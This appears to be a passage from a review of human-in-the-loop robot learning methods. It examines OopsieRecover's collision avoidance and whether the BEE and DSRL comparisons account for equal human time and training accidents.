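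OopsieRecover can also prevent a known accident after training. From a single correction, it learned not to hit the coffee machine's steam handle. The researchers then steered the simulated robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and the system detected the danger and avoided a collision each time. The simulator predicted the effects of each movement, so the predictions were much more accurate than they would be on a real robot. The method also can't represent contact forces, and it fails if none of the candidate movements is safe.

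### Comparing equal amounts of human time

In all five studies, the new method's developers also ran the comparison methods. None of the studies reports how results varied between operators. This matters particularly for ROVE and BEE, because a more skilled operator might hesitate less or correct more consistently, leaving less for these methods to improve.

None of the studies compared takeovers with scoring alone using the same amount of human time. The comparison between BEE and DSRL comes closest, because both had the same number of robot episodes and DSRL learned without corrections. In most tasks, a person still had to press a button when the robot succeeded. At 30 to 60 seconds per attempt, 90 attempts at hanging up the snack would take 45 to 90 minutes, not counting resets. DSRL may therefore have needed a person to watch the robot for nearly as long as BEE did, but to control it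 for much less time. Zhao and colleagues didn't record the time.

Even if the two methods had equal time, the 49-point gap between their average success rates wouldn't isolate the value of corrections, because the methods also change the VLA's actions in different ways. A better test would train BEE's policy on success labels alone and use the time saved on takeovers for more attempts. Those extra attempts might produce few successes to learn from in the snack task, where the VLA never succeeded at first, but they might work nearly as well as corrections in the charger task, where it already succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

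The studies also don't count collisions or damage during training. Zhao and colleagues report that BEE moved smoothly from the first few episodes, while RLT visibly jittered early on, and that BEE's operators took over less often in the real tasks. This suggests that BEE's training was gentler, but doesn't show whether it caused fewer accidents.
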